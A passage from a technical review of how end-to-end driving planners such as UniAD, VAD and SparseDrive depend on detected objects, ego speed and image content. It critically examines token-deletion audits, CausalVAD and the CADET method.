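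The timing of the deletion matters for the first of these. Suppose a cyclist is about to swing out around the van, and the ego vehicle slows down for both of them. With everyone present, the plan ends after 12 m (all distances here are invented). If a researcher deletes the van's query before the agents exchange information, the model forecasts that the cyclist will ride straight on, and the plan ends after 18 m. If the researcher deletes it afterwards, the cyclist's query still encodes that she will swing out, and the plan ends after 13 m. The 1 m change from the late deletion measures the direct effect of the van's query on the ego query. The 6 m change from the early deletion also includes the van's effect on the cyclist's forecast.

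VAD always has 300 agent queries, so the question of a filler comes up again. One option is to stop the ego query from attending to the van. In an attention step, the ego query receives a weighted average o of the agents' value vectors. If the van has weight a and value vector v, the average without it is

o′ = (o − a·v) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.2, removing the van also raises every other agent's weight by a quarter. Another option is to overwrite the van's query with an unused one from the same scene. VAD is trained to classify most of its queries as "no object", so unused queries are close to the learned null token from the first section. The researcher would also have to replace the position, because VAD encodes each agent's position separately from its query.

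### What each cut isolates

The table lists the main places where a researcher can delete the parked van. "Measures" refers to how the plan changes when the researcher makes only that edit and lets the later steps run as usual.

| Planner | Cut | Measures | Where the van remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Van's cells in the current grid | Information in those cells, used directly or through queries | Neighbouring cells, earlier frames, a track query from the previous frame |
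| UniAD | Track query, before motion forecasting | The van as a tracked agent, including its occupancy | Grid, ego query from tracking |
| UniAD | Only the planner's attention to the van's cells | The direct route from grid to plan | Track query, occupancy, other cells |
| UniAD | Van's cells in the occupancy map | The collision check | Everything the learned planner uses |
| VAD | Van's cells in the current grid | Information in those cells that reaches the queries | Neighbouring cells, earlier frames |
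| VAD | Agent query, before agents interact | The van's query, both directly and through other agents | Map queries, duplicates |
| VAD | Agent query, just before the ego query attends to it | The direct route from the van's query to the plan | Other agents' queries, map queries, duplicates |

No single cut removes the van completely from either planner. In UniAD, a researcher would have to cut at least the grid and the track query together. The two may well be redundant with each other, as the grid and the obstacle tokens can be in DriveInsight.

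### The evidence from retrained networks

There is little direct evidence about the effects of deleting object tokens in UniAD or VAD. Neither the UniAD paper nor the VAD paper deletes the query of an individual object. Guo and colleagues did this in SparseDrive but left UniAD and VAD to later work. The UniAD and VAD papers mainly compare networks trained separately with and without a given component.

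Jiang and colleagues removed the connection between VAD's ego query and its agent queries, so the planner could not attend to any other road user. The average error of the plan rose from 0.72 to 0.82 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.22% to 0.26%, or about four more plans out of 10,000. Without the connection to the map, the figures were 0.86 m and 0.29%.

That difference is surprisingly small. It suggests that open-loop driving on nuScenes rarely requires a reaction to a particular vehicle, at least by these measures. It doesn't show that the full VAD ignores other road users, because the network without the connection could learn during training to use other sources of information. Map queries, for example, come from the same grid as agent queries and may have come to include some information about traffic.

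UniAD's comparisons show a similar result for accuracy. A version that plans from the grid, with no tracking, mapping or forecasting, had an average error of 1.131 m, against 1.004 m for the complete system. The collision rates differed more, at 0.773% and 0.430%. Most of that difference came with the occupancy step, since a version with everything else still had a collision rate of 0.717%. Hu and colleagues conclude that both motion forecasting and occupancy are necessary for safe planning. Their results support this for UniAD as a system, but don't separate how much occupancy helps during training from how much the final collision check helps.

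### Planning with corrupted or blank camera images

Li, Yu and colleagues, a different group from the one that built DriveInsight, ran a more direct test in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Ego status means the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed, acceleration and yaw angle. They varied where UniAD and VAD receive ego status and scored all versions in the same way. They also built Ego-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras, only ego status and the driving command.

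The table's curb column gives the share of plans that cross a road boundary. Li and colleagues introduced this measure because the usual ones hardly penalize a plan for leaving the road.

| Planner | Ego status goes to | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | BEV encoder | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | BEV encoder and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
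| VAD-Base | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base | BEV encoder | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD-Base | BEV encoder and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Straight on at current speed | Is the whole input | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | Is the whole input | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |

Ego-MLP, a network with no camera input, has a slightly lower average error than the best version of either UniAD or VAD. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. UniAD keeps to the road better than Ego-MLP, so its cameras help in a way that the average error doesn't measure.

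These rows compare different networks. To test what a single trained planner relies on, Li and colleagues altered the camera images given to the official VAD model with ego status in its planner. The last two columns score the model's object detection and its map, and higher is better.

| Images | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb (%) | Detection | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
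| Glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.63 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 | 29.4 |
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 | 13.0 |

Artificial rain reduced VAD's detection score by more than a third and its map score by almost three quarters. The average planning error rose by 8 cm, and the collision rate fell slightly. When Li and colleagues blanked the images entirely, perception failed completely, but planning was largely unaffected. Changing the ego vehicle's speed, however, had a large effect, and at 100 m/s the plans became highly impractical.

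Altering the images is a crude edit that measures a total effect, but the result helps predict what finer edits will do. If VAD's scores hardly change when every object disappears from the images, then deleting one agent query from the same version will usually change the plan little. Many such small changes would show that this version relies on the car's own speed, but not whether VAD's design makes good use of agents in general.

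Still, an 8 cm increase in average error could mean that all plans got slightly worse, or that 4% of them got worse by 2 m and the rest stayed the same. Those 4% might be the scenes with a pedestrian in the road. As in CausalAgents, the change in error can also understate how far the plans moved. Measuring the plan change in each scene, and separately reporting the scenes where the driver braked or swerved, would have shown how far the plans moved and in which scenes.

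### Speed inside the agent queries

The VAD row with an error of 0.72 m complicates deletion tests because the official model still received ego status in its BEV encoder, even though Jiang and colleagues left it out of the planner in their main results to avoid a shortcut. Without ego status in the encoder, the error was 1.25 m.

In this version, VAD's ego query begins as the same learned vector in every scene, and the planner attends only to agent and map queries. Any benefit from ego status must therefore have passed through those queries. Part of the benefit may come from better perception, because the encoder uses the ego vehicle's motion to line up successive frames. But the queries can also contain the ego vehicle's speed. Deleting the parked van's query would then remove a little information about both the van and that speed. A researcher could check for this by deleting unused queries,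 which belong to no object. If the plan also changes then, part of the effect of deleting the van's query is due to something other than the loss of information about the van.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, also trace the shortcut to the BEV encoder. They argue that the root cause is mixing ego status with camera input too early, and that biased data makes the problem worse. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One follows VAD but leaves ego status out of the encoder. The other keeps ego status and plans directly from the BEV grid, without agent or map queries. Another module combines the two branches.

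Without ego status, the encoder no longer corrects for the ego vehicle's motion, so moving objects can blur in the grid. Tang and colleagues try to fix this by training the grid built without ego status to resemble the one built with it. They report that AdaptiveAD relies much less on ego status and reaches the best open-loop results on nuScenes.

The table by Li and colleagues fits their diagnosis, since ego status in the encoder alone lowered the error of both planners considerably. But it can't establish that early mixing is the root cause, because Ego-MLP has no encoder and does just as well by using ego status directly. As long as most recordings show a vehicle driving straight on, speed information will help a planner wherever the planner receives it.

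AdaptiveAD would also be harder to test by deletion than VAD. In the branch without ego status, the ego query attends to agents, the map and the grid. The other branch uses the grid alone, and the module that combines the two branches starts from an average over the whole grid. Deleting the van's query would leave all three routes from the grid open. The design may well reduce one shortcut, but it lacks VAD's most convenient property, that object information has to pass through the queries.

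### CausalVAD: subtracting the context

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, describe their method as a causal intervention on VAD's queries. They start from confounders, circumstances that influence both the scene and the driving. In their example, other vehicles brake mostly at junctions, so a planner may learn to slow down because it is at a junction and react too little to a car braking elsewhere.

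The standard remedy in causal inference is the backdoor adjustment. For a scene s, a driving decision Y and a context Z, it reads

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In an example with invented numbers, drivers slow down 90% of the time at junctions and 20% of the time elsewhere when cars in the next lane brake. Junctions account for 80% of the moments with braking cars, so drivers slow down in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of those moments. But only 25% of all moments are at junctions. The adjustment weights the two contexts by how common they are overall, which gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 37.5%, so braking cars in the next lane are a much weaker reason to slow down than the recordings suggest.

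For a driving network, nobody has a list of the contexts. Tang and colleagues build a substitute in several steps:

1. They run a trained VAD over the whole training set and save its object, map and agent queries.
2. For each of these three types, they sort the saved queries into clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype, which is meant to represent a typical driving context.
3. They add modules to VAD that compare each query with the prototypes of another type, for instance agent queries with map prototypes. From this comparison, a module estimates how much of the query merely reflects the context, scales the estimate and subtracts it from the query. Other modules correct the classification of objects and map elements in a similar way.
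4. They train the extended network from scratch, with the same loss as VAD.

Step 3 is roughly q′ = q − g·c(q, Z), where c is the estimated contribution of the context, Z denotes the prototypes and g is a learned scale. Tang and colleagues report that the resulting planner is more accurate and safer on nuScenes, and more robust to biased data and to noise meant to induce causal confusion.

Despite the name, this changes the network and its training rather than testing a finished planner. CausalVAD performs the subtraction every time it plans, on every query the subtraction applies to. This may produce a better planner, but it doesn't show which objects a given plan depends on.

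It's also unclear whether the subtraction performs the adjustment that the formula describes. The adjustment works only if Z contains the contexts that actually confound the planner's decisions. The prototypes come from the queries of an ordinary VAD, with whatever shortcuts that network has learned, and a cluster of similar queries need not correspond to a meaningful context such as "near a junction". The training loss still rewards agreement with the recorded driver, even when that agreement comes from a shortcut. The modules may also remove useful information. For example, the part of an agent query that is predictable from the map might indicate that a car is about to cross the ego vehicle's lane.

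Better robustness to noise would be consistent with Tang and colleagues' explanation, but extra modules and some built-in smoothing of the queries could also produce it. A version trained in the same way, with random vectors in place of the prototypes, would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) train a VAD-like planner after replacing points of the expert's path with nearby points on the lane's centre line. They also penalise plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. In closed-loop testing on Bench2Drive, their planner reached a driving score of 78.08, far above that of the same design trained by imitation alone, so the recorded paths seem to be part of the problem. The higher score doesn't establish whether the new planner brakes for the right car.

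CausalVAD's central claim would be fairly easy to test, because CausalVAD and VAD have the same kinds of queries. One could delete the map queries for pedestrian crossings from both trained planners at a few hundred empty junctions, and then delete the query for the car ahead in scenes where it brakes on an open road. If the training worked as intended, deleting the crossing queries should change CausalVAD's plan less than VAD's, and deleting the braking car's query should change CausalVAD's plan at least as much as VAD's.

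## CADET: deleting agent queries one by one in SparseDrive

*CADET*, a June 2026 preprint by Guo and colleagues at the carmaker Geely, audits SparseDrive by deleting its detected agents one at a time and using geometry to judge which agents ought to matter. Guo and colleagues use the published network unchanged, whereas Tang and colleagues retrained the planner for CausalVAD. They conclude that SparseDrive responds mostly to relevant agents, but that in some frames it depends just as heavily on an agent that can't affect the drive. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although it comes from very little driving. The second claim depends a lot on how they selected the agents they compared.

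### Fifty deletions per frame

SparseDrive detects agents and map elements in six camera images, and a planning head turns them into a plan. The audited version has 86 million parameters. For each frame, the audit goes as follows:

1. Run the whole network once and store the detected agents and the map.
2. Record the plan, which has six waypoints. The planning head attends to the 50 agents with the highest detection confidence.
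3. Set the feature vector of one of these agents to zero in the stored detections.
4. Run only the planning head again and record the relative plan change.
5. Restore the agent and repeat the last two steps for the next one.

The compute-heavy image processing runs only once per frame, so the full audit takes minutes on one 16 GB graphics card. The audit measures only the effect within the planner. This includes an agent's influence through other agents, because its query is deleted before the agent queries exchange information in the planning head, as with the early deletion of the van in VAD.

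Some information about the agent probably remains after deletion. The audit zeroes the agent's feature vector, but if the box beside it stays, the planning head still receives the agent's position, size and speed. The ego vehicle's own feature may also contain some information about the agent.

SparseDrive's last step makes a large plan change harder to interpret. In the design by Sun and colleagues, the planning head proposes several trajectories for each driving command and scores each one. A rule sets a trajectory's score to zero if it would hit another agent on that agent's predicted path, and the planner outputs the trajectory with the highest remaining score. Deleting an agent query can therefore change the plan by altering a trajectory or by making the planner switch to another one.

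Suppose one proposal covers 12 m and scores 0.41, while another covers 18 m and scores 0.40. Zeroing an agent far from the road changes both scores by 0.01, and the planner switches to the second proposal, making the plan 6 m longer. The agent then looks very influential, although almost any disturbance would have had the same effect. Recording every proposal and its score before and after each deletion would reveal such cases.

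### Scoring plausibility

Where CausalAgents used human labels to decide which agents should matter, Guo and colleagues calculate a plausibility between 0 and 1 for each agent i:

ρ_i = c_i · max(π_i, τ_i) · ω_i

Here c_i is the detector's confidence. The path relevance π_i measures how much the agent, or its predicted short-term motion, overlaps the corridor the ego vehicle will drive through. In the audit, this corridor extends 2 m to either side. The urgency τ_i is 1 − TTC_i/T_max, clipped to [0, 1], where TTC_i is the time to collision and T_max is a cut-off. The urgency is zero for agents that are stationary, off the path or moving away. The weight ω_i depends on the agent's class and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

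The audit then scales each plan change by the largest one in the scene, Ĩ_i = r_i / max_j r_j, and combines the two numbers:

PCR_i = Ĩ_i · (1 − ρ_i) · (1 + λσ_i)

PCR stands for physics-grounded causal reliance, and a high value marks an agent that the plan depends on for no physical reason. The term σ_i measures how much the agent's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets its weight. The audit of SparseDrive omits this term because a single frame contains no repeated measurements of the same agent. The audit flags an agent if its score exceeds 0.5. To avoid flagging plausible agents, a gate sets PCR_i to zero if ρ_i is at least 0.6.

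The table applies this to the scene from the first section, where deleting the lead car changed the plan by 7.9 m and deleting the parked van changed it by 0.53 m. I has the values of Ĩ. The scene now also includes a trailer in a yard well to the right of the road, and deleting it changes the plan by 5.0 m. All the inputs are invented, and the class weights are 1.

| | Lead car | Trailer in a yard | Parked van |
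|---|---|---|---|
| Plan change r | 7.9 m | 5.0 m | 0.53 m |
| Scaled influence Ĩ | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Confidence c | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Path relevance π | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Urgency τ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausibility ρ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Ĩ · (1 − ρ) | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Score after the gate | 0 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The audit correctly flags the trailer. It doesn't flag the lead car, but it wouldn't have done so without the gate either, because 0.10 is far below the threshold. A gate at 0.6 can never change a decision here. An agent with a plausibility of 0.5 scores at most 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which isn't enough for a flag, and more plausible agents score less. Guo and colleagues report that moving the gate between 0.4 and 0.8 hardly affects their results. They attribute this to the high plausibility of relevant agents, but for gates above 0.5 the arithmetic alone explains it.

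The van's path relevance of 0.45 assumes that π is the share of the van's width inside the corridor (0.9 m of 2 m). Without the lead car and the trailer, the van would be the most influential agent in the frame, so its scaled influence would rise from 0.07 to 1 with no change in how the planner treats it. Its score would then be 0.59, and the audit would flag it even though the planner was only keeping a sensible distance from a parked van.

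This happens because the scaling gives the most influential agent in every frame an influence of 1, even if deleting that agent moves the plan by only a centimetre. The audit then flags the agent if its plausibility is below 0.5. Requiring a minimum plan change in metres, like the thresholds Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set for PlanT 2.0, would prevent flags for trivial effects.

### Planted shortcuts

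Nobody knows which shortcuts SparseDrive has learned, so Guo and colleagues first tested the score where they knew the answer. Their synthetic benchmark, SpurGen, has 400 scenes, split almost equally between sun, rain and night. A hand-written planner drives in them, and its rules include two deliberate shortcuts. It reacts to mailboxes in all conditions and to billboards only in sunshine. An earlier version of the preprint lists the objects and their average scores:

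| Object | Count | Role | Mean plausibility ρ | Mean scaled influence Ĩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 402 | Relevant | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pedestrian | 153 | Relevant | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Tree | 851 | Harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 204 | Shortcut | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Billboard | 171 | Shortcut in sunshine | 0.00 | 0.25 |

That version counts 255 of the 1,781 objects as shortcuts, presumably the 204 mailboxes and the 51 or so billboards in sunny scenes.

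They compared CADET with simpler rules for choosing objects, then removed the chosen objects from the planner's input, a step they call test-time causal masking. The next table gives the results for the default planner. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged objects that are shortcuts, with recall, the share of shortcuts that the rule flags. Stability is 1, its maximum, when editing irrelevant objects doesn't change the plan. Response measures whether the plan still reacts to relevant objects.

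| Rule for choosing objects to mask | F1 | Stability | Response | Objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | | 0.80 | 0.69 | |
| Random choice | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 13% |
| Lowest detection confidence | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 13% |
| High influence | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 38% |
| Low plausibility | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Influence that varies between conditions | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 27% |
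| CADET | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 13% |

Selecting objects by influence alone flags pedestrians as well as mailboxes, so its precision is only 0.34, compared with 0.95 for CADET. When the flagged objects are masked, the planner barely responds to relevant objects. Selecting by plausibility alone removes every tree. The rule based on variation misses the mailboxes because the planner reacts to them in all weather. It also flags objects such as pedestrians, around which the planner is rightly more cautious at night. This supports the first section's argument that the planner's behaviour alone can't identify a shortcut that works in all conditions.

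The benchmark is much less informative about how CADET would do on a real planner. It labels an object a shortcut if the planner reacts to it and it is off the road. CADET's score uses the same two criteria, multiplying a measure of the reaction by a measure of being off the road. Relevant objects have an average plausibility of about 0.8, so they are easy to separate from mailboxes, at 0.06. SpurGen has no planted shortcut in the ego lane and no off-road object that a good driver would watch. The F1 of 0.92 therefore shows that CADET can find shortcuts that are off the road and affect the planner.

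A rule based on low detection confidence also did as well as influence, with an F1 of 0.50, although it doesn't use the plan. The shortcuts planted in SpurGen apparently tend to have low confidence. Confidence is also a factor in ρ, so part of CADET's advantage might come from a correlation that may not exist on real roads.

CADET's results also vary with the planner. F1 was 0.96 when the hand-written planner relied strongly on its shortcuts, 0.61 when it relied weakly on them, and 0.75 for a planner weighted towards relevant objects. The scaling probably explains some of this. If a planner reacts very strongly to a pedestrian, a mailbox with less than half the pedestrian's influence can't reach the threshold, even if the mailbox is irrelevant.

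Guo and colleagues separately tested the term for variation between conditions on 2,000 artificial agents, 500 for each of four types. One type was shortcuts that look moderately plausible but work only in some conditions. Scoring by influence and plausibility alone found 19% of these, and adding the variation term raised this to 77%. The test mostly confirms the score's arithmetic, because the types were defined by the same three quantities that the score uses. It does indicate what the audit of SparseDrive could miss, since the variation term was inactive in that audit.

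### A stability test that a mask passes by construction

Masking low-plausibility objects gave a perfect stability of 1.00 on all four hand-written planners. Guo and colleagues themselves note that such a result can be meaningless.

Stability can't be tested by deleting the objects with low plausibility and checking whether the plan changes, because the masking rule has already removed those objects. Suppose a scene has two cars on the road and seven objects beside it, all seven with ρ below 0.2. The masking rule removes the seven before the planner runs, so the test has nothing left to delete. The planner receives the same two cars both times and produces the same plan. The stability is therefore exactly 1, and it would be 1 even if ρ were badly wrong and one of the seven were a child about to run into the road.

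To avoid this, the test must choose which objects to delete without using ρ. In SpurGen, Guo and colleagues can delete the objects they built to be irrelevant. If ρ wrongly gives a mailbox a high value, the mask keeps it, the test deletes it, and the plan may change, so the test can catch errors in ρ. But a rule that masks far too much still does well, because once the mask has removed every irrelevant object, this test has nothing left to delete either.

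Their other remedy is to insert an object, so that a masking rule can't pass just because it already removed the object the test would delete. If someone adds a mailbox beside the road while keeping the mask fixed, the planner's input changes, and the plan stays the same only if the planner doesn't react to mailboxes there.

The test can measure two useful things, depending on whether the masking rule runs again after the insertion. If it does, a rule that deletes everything off the road will delete the new mailbox too, so the test measures how well the rule recognises mailboxes. If the mask stays fixed, the test measures how the planner reacts to a mailbox that the mask doesn't cover. In that case, masking other mailboxes should help little, because it doesn't change the planner's rules.

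A planner that ignores everything would also score well on stability alone. The response column is meant to expose this, but in SpurGen, CADET and the rule that masks 67% of all objects both score 0.69 on it. Trees have almost no influence on the hand-written planner, so removing them doesn't lower the score. For a trained network, an input with two-thirds of its objects missing might be outside the training distribution.

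### The audit covers about two scenes

Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive on 81 frames from the small "mini" edition of nuScenes. At two frames per second and about 20 seconds per scene, 81 frames amount to roughly two scenes. They deleted 4,016 queries, almost 50 per frame.

Deleting an agent with a plausibility of at least 0.6 caused an average relative change of 0.046 in the plan, compared with 0.005 for agents below 0.2. On a plan the size of the one in the first section, these changes would be about 1 m and 10 cm, summed over the six waypoints as in r. The ratio between them, 9.5 when calculated from the unrounded values, is the paper's main evidence that SparseDrive depends mostly on relevant agents.

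That evidence is reasonably strong for these scenes. The researchers sorted the agents by geometry, not by influence, so the method doesn't guarantee a high ratio. Distance could explain part of the ratio, since a planner that only reacted to whatever was near and ahead would also produce a high one.

But a breakdown in the paper includes only 64 plausible agents, fewer than one per frame, compared with 3,151 implausible ones. Consecutive frames are half a second apart, so a car that stays in front of the ego vehicle for ten seconds would account for 20 of the 64. The average for plausible agents may therefore come from only a few vehicles.

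The ratio is also per agent, and implausible agents are about fifty times as common as plausible ones. The individual effects add up to roughly 64 × 0.041 = 2.6 for the plausible agents, using the average from the same breakdown, and 3,151 × 0.005 = 16 for the implausible ones. Effects of separate deletions don't strictly add up, and many of the small ones may come from the zeros used as filler. Still, "mostly relevant" is true of SparseDrive per agent but may not hold for its plan as a whole.

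On average, 2.26 agents per frame had more than half the influence of the strongest agent, and CADET flagged 1.63 of them. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that CADET is more selective than influence alone. It also means that, by CADET's standard, about 72% of these agents had no good physical reason to be so influential. Either SparseDrive has a bigger problem than the ratio of 9.5 suggests, or CADET's standard for a good physical reason is too narrow.

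The researchers cleared the planning head's memory before each frame to keep the frames independent. This makes deletion cleaner, because the deleted agent can't return from an earlier frame. But Sun and colleagues designed the planner to use that memory. Each agent's feature attends to its own history, and the planner takes its first estimate of the ego vehicle's speed from its prediction in the previous frame, so clearing the memory also removes that estimate.

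A planner in this state might depend on other agents differently. It might, for example, judge its own speed from the movement of surrounding traffic, including cars that could never get in its way. If so, some of the dependence on implausible agents could disappear in normal driving. The average path error was 0.89 m in the audit, compared with 0.58 m for the larger version of SparseDrive on the full validation set. The missing memory, the smaller network and the choice of scenes could all contribute to this difference. Running the audit both with and without memory would help separate the effect of memory from the other two.

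### A maximum compared with an average

Guo and colleagues claim that SparseDrive sometimes depends heavily on irrelevant agents, based partly on a comparison of average influence. The most influential implausible agent in each frame had an influence of 0.048, averaged over all frames, compared with 0.046 for an average plausible agent. They conclude that the strongest irrelevant agent moves the plan as much as a relevant one.

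The 0.048 is the largest of about 39 values in each frame, so it would be well above the average even if no agent were special. Suppose the influences of the 39 agents follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, with an average of 0.005. The expected maximum is then

0.005 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/39) = 0.021

So a maximum four times the average would be unremarkable. The measured maximum is more than twice that, which suggests that a few implausible agents do stand out. But they may stand out because deleting them changes which of two nearly equal trajectories the planner chooses, or because a zero vector is the most unusual input for them, so the result doesn't show that the planner has learned something wrong about them.

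Comparing the maximum for each group wouldn't solve the problem. Most frames have at most one or two plausible agents, so the maximum for that group would be close to its average. A better check would be to repeat the audit with another filler, such as the average feature vector. If the same agent is usually the strongest under both fillers, its influence is more likely to be real. If the strongest agent changes with the filler, the 0.048 is mostly an effect of taking the largest of many noisy values.

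### Influential because selected for influence

A second comparison has a similar fault. The 150 flagged agents had an average influence of 0.056, while the 64 plausible agents had 0.041. Guo and colleagues call this "a direct, internal signature of causal confusion". (The 150 flags don't quite match the 1.63 per frame given elsewhere in the paper, which would make 132.)

An agent can be flagged only if its influence is more than half the largest in its frame. The plausible agents did not have to meet this condition, and some of them had little influence, which lowers their group's average.

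In an invented frame, five plausible agents have influences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, and five implausible agents have the same influences and a plausibility of zero. Both groups average 0.04. The largest influence is 0.08, so CADET flags the implausible agents above 0.04, which are those with 0.06 and 0.08. The flagged agents average 0.07, 75% more than the plausible ones, although the planner treats plausible and implausible agents identically.

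A fair comparison would apply the same condition to both groups, averaging only the plausible agents that also have more than half the largest influence in their frame. That average would probably exceed 0.041 and might exceed 0.056. The paper's data are enough to calculate it. The current figures show that some implausible agents have considerable influence, but they don't support a comparison with plausible agents.

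### Masking the flagged agents

Guo and colleagues then masked the flagged agents in SparseDrive and let it plan again. For comparison, they also masked all agents with high influence.

| Version of SparseDrive | Average path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Stability | Agents masked per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.887 | 0 |
| High-influence agents masked | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.881 | 2.26 |
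| CADET's flagged agents masked | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.896 | 1.63 |

CADET concludes that masking improves the planner's causal robustness, since stability rises. Because path error hardly changes despite this improvement, the paper argues that path error is unsuited to measuring what a planner relies on.

Stability rose by 1% (0.009) and the path error rose by 8% (0.07 m). If the change in path error is too small to count, it's hard to see why the change in stability should count, especially as the paper gives no uncertainty for either. The collision figures are even weaker evidence. A rate of 0.08% is far less than one plan in 81, so it must be an average over waypoints or time horizons. If it is an average over one, two and three seconds, a single colliding waypoint at the end of one plan would give about 0.07%.

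The gain in stability may also be partly circular. Real recordings don't list which objects are irrelevant, so the safer test from SpurGen isn't available. In an earlier version of the preprint, the researchers measured stability on nuScenes by deleting all the implausible agents, and the unchanged planner scored 0.884. The newer baseline is 0.887, close enough that the test is probably the same. If so, masking removes some of the agents that the test deletes, and stability should rise more or less automatically.

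In that case, the small size of the rise needs explaining. Stability was 0.113 below 1 before masking and 0.104 below afterwards, so removing the flagged agents eliminated only 8% of the plan's sensitivity to implausible agents. The rest must come from the other 37 or so implausible agents in each frame, each of which has little influence on its own. CausalAgents found the same pattern in forecasters. SparseDrive may use the surrounding traffic as a whole, perhaps to judge the shape of the road, or it may handle a scene badly when most of its agents are set to zero.

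The camera-free network in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) better supports the argument about path error. The masking experiment adds little, because it would have to show a large change in what the planner relies on with only a small change in error, and the only measure of reliance barely changed.

The slightly higher error could also mean that some of the flagged agents were useful. If a planner relies on an agent for no good reason, removing that agent should on average improve the plan or leave it as good as before. Instead, both open-loop measures got worse. With so few frames this could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that masking makes SparseDrive safer, and no one has tested this in closed loop.

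One result in favour of the masking is that it didn't make the planner less responsive to the cars that matter. The average influence of the plausible agents was 0.0407 before masking the flagged agents and 0.0409 after.

### Geometry as the standard of relevance

Physical plausibility has advantages over human labels because it takes almost no effort to compute, gives the same result every time and needs no access to the training data. Guo and colleagues call it an external anchor, independent of the training distribution. The formula is independent, but its inputs come from SparseDrive's own detector. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an error in an agent's position or speed makes the plausibility wrong too.

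The formula can also rate relevant agents too low. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb to cross is stationary and outside the corridor, so both π and τ are zero. A careful driver slows down for her, and the CausalAgents labellers would presumably have marked her as relevant. CADET also gives agents behind or to the side a plausibility near zero, so it could flag a planner for reacting to a vehicle approaching from behind during a merge. The researchers found an error of this type in SpurGen, where CADET sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in.

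Using detection confidence causes a different problem, because doubt about whether a car exists is no reason to think it would be harmless if it did. If the class weight is 1, a car directly ahead with a detection confidence of 0.45 has a plausibility of at most 0.45. It can then score up to 0.55, and the audit would flag it.

Conversely, the formula does not flag dependence on any object in the ego lane. For example, PlanT 2.0 relies on traffic cones, but when the roadworks are in the ego lane, the cones are highly plausible and CADET would give them a score of zero. It could flag them only in a scene where the roadworks are off to one side and the planner still swerves. CADET would also miss that PlanT 2.0 ignored the warning sign, because an object without influence scores zero whatever its plausibility.

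The audit covers only agents that SparseDrive detects. The building facade from the first section and the mailboxes and billboards in the synthetic benchmark have no agent queries, because nuScenes detectors don't learn to find them. A facade could still affect the plan through the ego feature, but zeroing agents one by one would never reveal that effect.

The researchers acknowledge that the audit tested only one planner, on single frames from the mini edition of nuScenes, with no closed-loop driving. They also say that no method can separate true causes from universal shortcuts with certainty. A simple next step would be to show people the 150 flagged agents, mixed with unflagged ones and without their scores, and ask which a driver should take into account. If people pick many of the flagged agents, the errors come from the geometry at least as often as from the planner.

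## Removing an object from the image and removing its token

The CADET audit can delete only what SparseDrive's detector reports, so it can't test a mailbox or a facade that has no query. By editing the image instead, a researcher can remove anything the camera shows, rerun the whole system and compare the plans. Two studies from 2026 did this with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce text as well as a planned path.

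Token edits give cleaner evidence than image edits about how a planner uses the objects it receives, as long as the result doesn't depend on what replaces the token. They can't show whether the complete system would react to an object on the road. Image edits can show this in principle, but neither study measured it well.

### Painting out every detected object

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1, a driving model from Nvidia. They took one frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes, choosing frames with many objects. A segmentation network outlined each detected object, and Google's Gemini filled the outlined area with plausible background, a step called inpainting. This produced 3,062 edited images, about 15 per frame, each with one object missing.

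Alpamayo 1 samples its plans at random, so the researchers averaged several samples for each image. Their main measure is the average deviation:

AD = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ p̄_t^edited − p̄_t^original ‖

Here p̄_t is the average planned position at time t, and T is the number of time steps. The final deviation, FD, is the distance between the two last positions. In the first section's example, deleting the lead vehicle changed the plan by r = 7.9 m, which corresponds to an AD of 2.4 m and an FD of 6.1 m.

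| Class | Objects | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 1.454 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1.022 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 |
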